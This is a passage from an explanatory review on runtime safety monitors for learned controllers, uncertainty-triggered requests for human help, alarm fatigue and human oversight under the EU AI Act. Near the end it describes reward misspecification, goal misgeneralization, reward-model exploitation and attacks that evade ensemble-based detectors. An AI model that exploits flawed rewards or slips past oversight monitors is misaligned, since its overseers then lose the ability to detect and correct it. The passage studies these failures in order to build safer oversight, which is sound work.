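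The first balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. A small neural network does the balancing, and a classical controller is the fallback. From the equations of motion, Nesti and colleagues computed a region of states from which the classical controller can bring the pendulum back upright. For a state $x$, made up of two angles and two speeds, the region is

$$x^\top P x < 1$$

where the matrix $P$ sets the region's shape. The left-hand side is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor checks it every 2 milliseconds and switches to the classical controller when the state leaves the region. The network regains control only when the value has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard enough that the network began to lose it, the classical controller took over and recovered the balance.

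This monitor works regardless of how confident the network is, and it also catches failures unrelated to uncertainty, such as an output that arrives too late. It tests whether the fallback can still succeed, which is the right condition to test. The truck's fallback applies a simple version of this test when it checks the braking distance.

The guarantee depends on the equations, and a strict guarantee also requires predicting the state one step ahead, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because the computed region was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated many states at the edge of the region, varying the physical parameters by 5%. The classical controller never failed from these states, though they acknowledge that such sampling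 is not proof.

Computing a recoverable region is much harder for a vehicle among other road users. For their second system, a rover that drives along a corridor with obstacles, Nesti and colleagues used safety zones based on measured distances instead. A conservative region also restricts the learned controller more than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) with several safe controllers and regions that the system recalculates for its current circumstances. Their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

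A critic can also help choose between two controllers without any uncertainty estimate. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback that provably reaches a goal, though inefficiently. At each step, the method chooses between them by comparing the critic's value with a few reference numbers and drawing a random number. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, the combination still reaches the goal and stays there. The proof does not cover collisions on the way, so the method cannot replace a safety monitor.

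Uncertainty thresholds and a verified layer complement each other. A Simplex monitor that checks only the physical state does not respond to an unfamiliar situation until that state nears the edge of the safe region, but a critic's epistemic uncertainty may rise much earlier. Nesti and colleagues mention uncertainty estimates as a possible addition to their monitor but did not test them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a similar combination, with calibrated thresholds from testing and safety constraints from formal verification. Hoel and colleagues also expect a real vehicle to need an underlying safety layer. With such a layer, the vehicle's safety would not depend on the critic being right, and the agent's own thresholds would make emergency interventions rarer.

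## Deciding when to call a human, and what the signal cannot show

A fallback policy can hold a truck at a junction, but the agent learns nothing from it about the unfamiliar traffic. A human operator may know what to do next, and the agent can train on the answer. But operators are slow and expensive, so the agent has to choose when to call one.

### Which uncertainty is a reason to ask

Epistemic uncertainty is the natural trigger for calling a human because an operator who knows the tunnel can supply the information the agent lacks. Once the agent has trained on enough of the operator's answers, its uncertainty about tunnels should fall and it should need to ask less often.

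When the wind on the ledge makes aleatoric uncertainty high, an operator can't predict the gusts any better than the agent can, but can judge whether a 5% risk of a fall is acceptable. One such judgement can usually cover a whole class of situations, so the designer can build it into a threshold instead of having the agent ask the operator at every gust.

There is an exception when the person can see more than the agent, for example through a camera at a blind corner. Some decisions also carry such high stakes that a person should take responsibility for them even without better information.

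*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021) adapts UA-DQN to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and proposes showing doctors both kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty would be high when the agent has little relevant data behind its recommendation, and aleatoric uncertainty would be high when similar patients respond unpredictably, which matters even if the recommendation is sound. The display is only a sketch, so it is not yet known whether doctors would make better decisions with two numbers than with one.

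### Agents that ask for advice while they learn

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) gives a critic five output heads on shared layers. The agent measures the variance between the heads' values, averaged over all actions. When this average exceeds a fixed threshold and some of the advice budget remains, the agent follows a demonstrator instead of its own policy.

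The first test was a grid with holes, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. Next to a hole, every action has a 25% chance of causing a fall. Learning doesn't remove this randomness, so an agent that asked for advice whenever the outcome was uncertain could keep asking there until its budget ran out. Da Silva and colleagues' agent stopped asking before using all 700 steps of its advice budget. Over 200 runs, it did as well as the best alternative, importance advising, which used the whole budget. Importance advising gives help where the demonstrator's values for the best and worst actions differ most, so the demonstrator must watch the agent constantly.

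In the video game Pong, the agent that received uncertainty-based advice did better than agents that received importance-based advice, random advice or none. This result is less certain, because it comes from 20 runs and the error bands are only 60% confidence intervals.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* uses both uncertainties to decide when a simulated car gets expert advice at junctions without traffic lights. Asking for advice when aleatoric uncertainty is high makes sense here because the expert is a rule-based program that has the positions of all vehicles, including those hidden from the car's sensors. The car gets advice during training but drives alone in the tests. The budget in the table is the share of training during which it could receive advice.

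| Advice during training | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps at a time, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Five steps at a time, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps at a time, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Single-step advice gave no benefit, probably because the agent never saw a complete manoeuvre. With too much advice, the agent performed worse than with none. The best setting gained 5 to 7 percentage points, but the standard deviations were mostly between 3 and 9 points and each setting had only three training runs, so the exact ranking of the settings is uncertain.

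The car's thresholds are percentiles of its recent uncertainty values. Once those values settle, a fixed share of them will exceed the threshold however competent the agent is. That is tolerable in training with a free expert, but a deployed agent with such a threshold would keep calling its operator about situations it handles well.

### What happens when the helper is a person

The helpers in both studies were programs, whereas *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tested real people supervising robots. The robots learn by imitating a human operator. They ask for help when a situation is novel, measured by disagreement between several copies of the policy, or when a critic trained for this purpose predicts a low chance of finishing the task.

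The second trigger, for risk, catches familiar steps that are easy to get wrong, such as threading a ring over a peg. In a simulated version of this task, robots trained with both triggers later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when either trigger was missing. When human help was still available after training, they succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with both triggers, 18 without the risk trigger and 12 without the novelty trigger. So an alarm based only on epistemic uncertainty would probably miss some failures that a critic could predict.

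Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. In the two older methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, a robot requests help when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the person's. In HG-DAgger, people watch the robots continuously and decide when to step in, which left the participants no time for the game.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
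|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game |

Participants found SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suggest this was because SafeDAgger interrupted people often and HG-DAgger required them to watch three robots at once. The study had only ten participants, but the differences in completed tasks were large.

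The number of requests is a poor measure of the work they cause. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $I$ is the number of human actions in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, counted in time steps. When a person trained a single robot, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful episode, while LazyDAgger needed 1.46 and 13.2. The two burdens, $0.88L + 43.6$ and $1.46L + 13.2$, are equal when $L$ is about 52. ThriftyDAgger therefore saves effort during training only if each interruption costs the person more than about 52 time steps, or roughly half an episode. That may be true of someone writing a report, but not of someone who is already watching the robot.

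### When asking at random works well

In many deployments, an agent will not have practised asking for help before it needs it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. An agent masters its training tasks alone, then faces changed tasks with an expert available, which is again a program. At each step the agent decides whether to act or hand over control, and it loses some reward for each step the expert controls.

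Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, from grid puzzles to a simulated robot arm, and tested more than 2,600 policies for handing over control to an expert. No method came first in more than three environments. One of the strongest methods called the expert at random, with a probability tuned in advance. Methods based on the agent's confidence in its chosen action beat a more elaborate detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments.

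Danesh and colleagues tuned the probability or a threshold without access to the expert by simulating the test. They trained a deliberately weak agent on fewer tasks and used the fully trained agent as the expert. The simulation generally selected good settings, and a designer could use it to set an alarm threshold before deployment. It works only if the weak agent struggles about as much in the simulation as the real agent will in use. They left out environments where they couldn't arrange this.

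None of the benchmark's 23 methods used disagreement between critics, so its results don't show how well that signal would work. They do show that a trigger needs to be compared with random calls that use the same total amount of help. If an agent struggles almost everywhere in a new environment, the timing of its calls matters little, and even a well-designed trigger can do almost no better than random.

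A near-optimal policy, trained with access to the test tasks and the expert, did much better than the ordinary methods in 10 environments. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when they could see the raw observations instead of only the agent's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone learns little usable information about when it needs help.

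### What theory promises, and what it assumes about the helper

Experiments like these count failures, so they are of limited use when even one failure is unacceptable. Some theorists have asked whether an agent can learn to avoid irreversible mistakes without making any. It can't by trial and error, since any untried action may be disastrous, but it can if it is able to ask a mentor who knows the safe action.

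*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It keeps just enough of the most probable models for their total probability to exceed $\beta$, and plans for the worst of them. To decide whether to hand control to a mentor, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. It hands over if this estimate exceeds the value it expects from its own worst-case plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

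Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, consider a model $\mu_E$ that matches the real world until $E$ occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. If the agent initially gives this model a probability of $w(\mu_E)$, the chance that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

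$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

With an initial probability of 0.001, $\beta$ must be 0.9999 to bring this limit down to 10%. The theorem is attractive because the designer doesn't need to describe $E$ to the agent. But a designer who can't describe $E$ can't calculate $w(\mu_E)$ either, so they can't tell how pessimistic the agent needs to be.

The proof assumes that the agent's list of models includes a true model of the world and the mentor's true policy. It does not rule out the mentor causing the event. No practical algorithm exists for the general case, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as a guide for approximations.

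*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use these calculations over world models. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Without further assumptions, an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the possible inputs fall into 10,000 equally common groups. Each group has its own safe action, which the mentor always knows, and an answer about one group reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. If the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 groups never get an answer. Guessing between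 two actions in those groups leads to about 450,000 mistakes, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe through all of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The second result is positive but needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and what is safe for one input must be nearly as safe for similar inputs. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and occasionally asks the mentor at random times to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor, when asked, chose the action the agent now proposes. This distance test is an epistemic trigger because it responds to missing data. Both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor shrink to zero over time.

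They may shrink very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the proven limit on questions over $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

If we ignore constants and logarithms, the theorem would allow up to 100,000 questions in a million steps for $n = 1$ and about 720,000 for $n = 10$. Real agents might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent can face infinitely many states, can't undo its mistakes and never restarts. They prove that its average reward still approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. As far as they know, this is the first such proof.

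All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. A mentor whose actions each carry a one-in-a-million risk has only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps safely, and the theorems don't guarantee that the agent will do better. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications with no reliably safe mentor. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and always answers before the agent has to act, whereas human operators get tired, disagree with each other and take time to understand the situation.

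### 209 alarms, nine of them real

The number of alarms an operator receives depends heavily on how rare real problems are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and 10 are anomalous. The alarm detects 90% of the anomalies and goes off in 2% of normal decisions.

| | Anomalous | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |
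| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of decisions is anomalous, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8%. For half the alarms to be real, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 2% of normal cases to about 0.09%.

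This detector would do very well in a benchmark, with an AUROC of about 0.99 if the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow two bell curves of equal width. AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so a designer has to estimate their frequency separately to judge whether the number of alarms will be manageable.

At one decision per second, 209 alarms in 10,000 seconds means one every 48 seconds. If each takes 30 seconds to check, one agent takes up 63% of an operator's time, so one operator cannot handle two agents. Real alarms often cluster, so combining those from the same incident would reduce the load, although the operator may still face several incidents at once.

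People tend to start ignoring alarms when most of them are false, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. If the operator eventually acts on only half the real alarms, the system catches 4.5 of the 10 anomalies. With the same bell curves, a stricter threshold that gives false alarms in 0.2% of normal cases would detect about 68% of anomalies and produce only 27 alarms, about 7 of them real. If the operator acts on 90% of those, the system catches about 6 anomalies. A less sensitive alarm can therefore be safer, but only if people pay more attention to it, which the designer would have to measure.

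The operator's response time sets a second limit. If an operator needs 10 seconds to understand the scene, Hoel and colleagues' truck travels 150 metres at full speed before the operator can decide what to do. It needs another 37.5 metres to stop, so the alarm must sound at least 187.5 metres from the line, and each episode begins only 200 metres away. A remote operator therefore can't replace an automatic fallback in this task. The truck should stop by itself first and then ask how to proceed.

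### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the system or stop it in a safe state. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply, so it could cover an agent that controls a power grid. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval law.

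Uncertainty estimates could help operators spot anomalies and understand the agent's limits, but the article doesn't require them, whether or not they separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An alarm alone can't satisfy the article, because an operator must also be able to step in when no alarm sounds. The article also calls for designers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A display that shows "low uncertainty" most of the time could make that bias worse. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Handling 209 alarms in under three hours would put those people under considerable strain.

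### What low uncertainty does not show

A critic learns to predict the reward its designer specified, so it can be confident and accurate even when that reward is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot earns points for speed and loses none for forcing cyclists off the path. The more often it does this, the more data its critics have, and the more closely their predictions agree that it earns more points. All the critics in the ensemble learn from the same rewards, so their disagreement can't reveal the missing penalty. A mentor who steers around cyclists can provide the information that the reward lacks, but the robot gets it only if something other than critic disagreement prompts it to ask.

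Even with a correct reward, the agent may learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game with a coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. The training data fitted "get the coin" and "reach the end" equally well, so an ideal learner would have been uncertain between the two. An ensemble shows this uncertainty only if its members learn different goals. If position is easier than the coin for all of them to learn, they will agree on the wrong goal.

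The third gap is inputs designed to deceive the agent. An ensemble's disagreement is calculated from the input, so an attacker who has copies of the networks can search for an input that causes a harmful action while keeping the disagreement low. In image recognition, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors by designing attacks with the detector in mind. Good results on random noise or unusual weather are therefore not evidence of security against an attacker.

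### Language models without a critic

Many language models trained by reinforcement learning have no critic, so there is no critic uncertainty to measure. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 model, leaves out the value network that serves as the critic in PPO. It samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and calculates each answer's training signal by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of eight answers score 1 and two score 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a signal of 0.58 and each wrong answer gets −1.73.

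The spread of scores within a group is a poor substitute for a critic's epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much the model's answers vary in quality, so it is zero if all eight answers in a group are wrong. After deployment, there is also usually nobody to score the answers.

Some developers have returned to critics. ByteDance's VAPO (2025) trains its critic before reinforcement learning begins, and it scored 60 on a mathematics competition where the company's earlier method without a critic had scored 50. However, VAPO uses the critic to improve training, and the critic doesn't report epistemic uncertainty. Other researchers train ensembles of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that these ensembles reduce the exploitation of scoring errors but don't eliminate it, because the members share some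 of those errors.

Language models can also learn, without a critic, when to ask for help. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. In April 2026, leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice the gaps themselves. Elfeki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can improve models' judgement about when to ask. These tasks leave out information about what the user wants, and training a critic on a fixed reward would not teach it to detect that gap.
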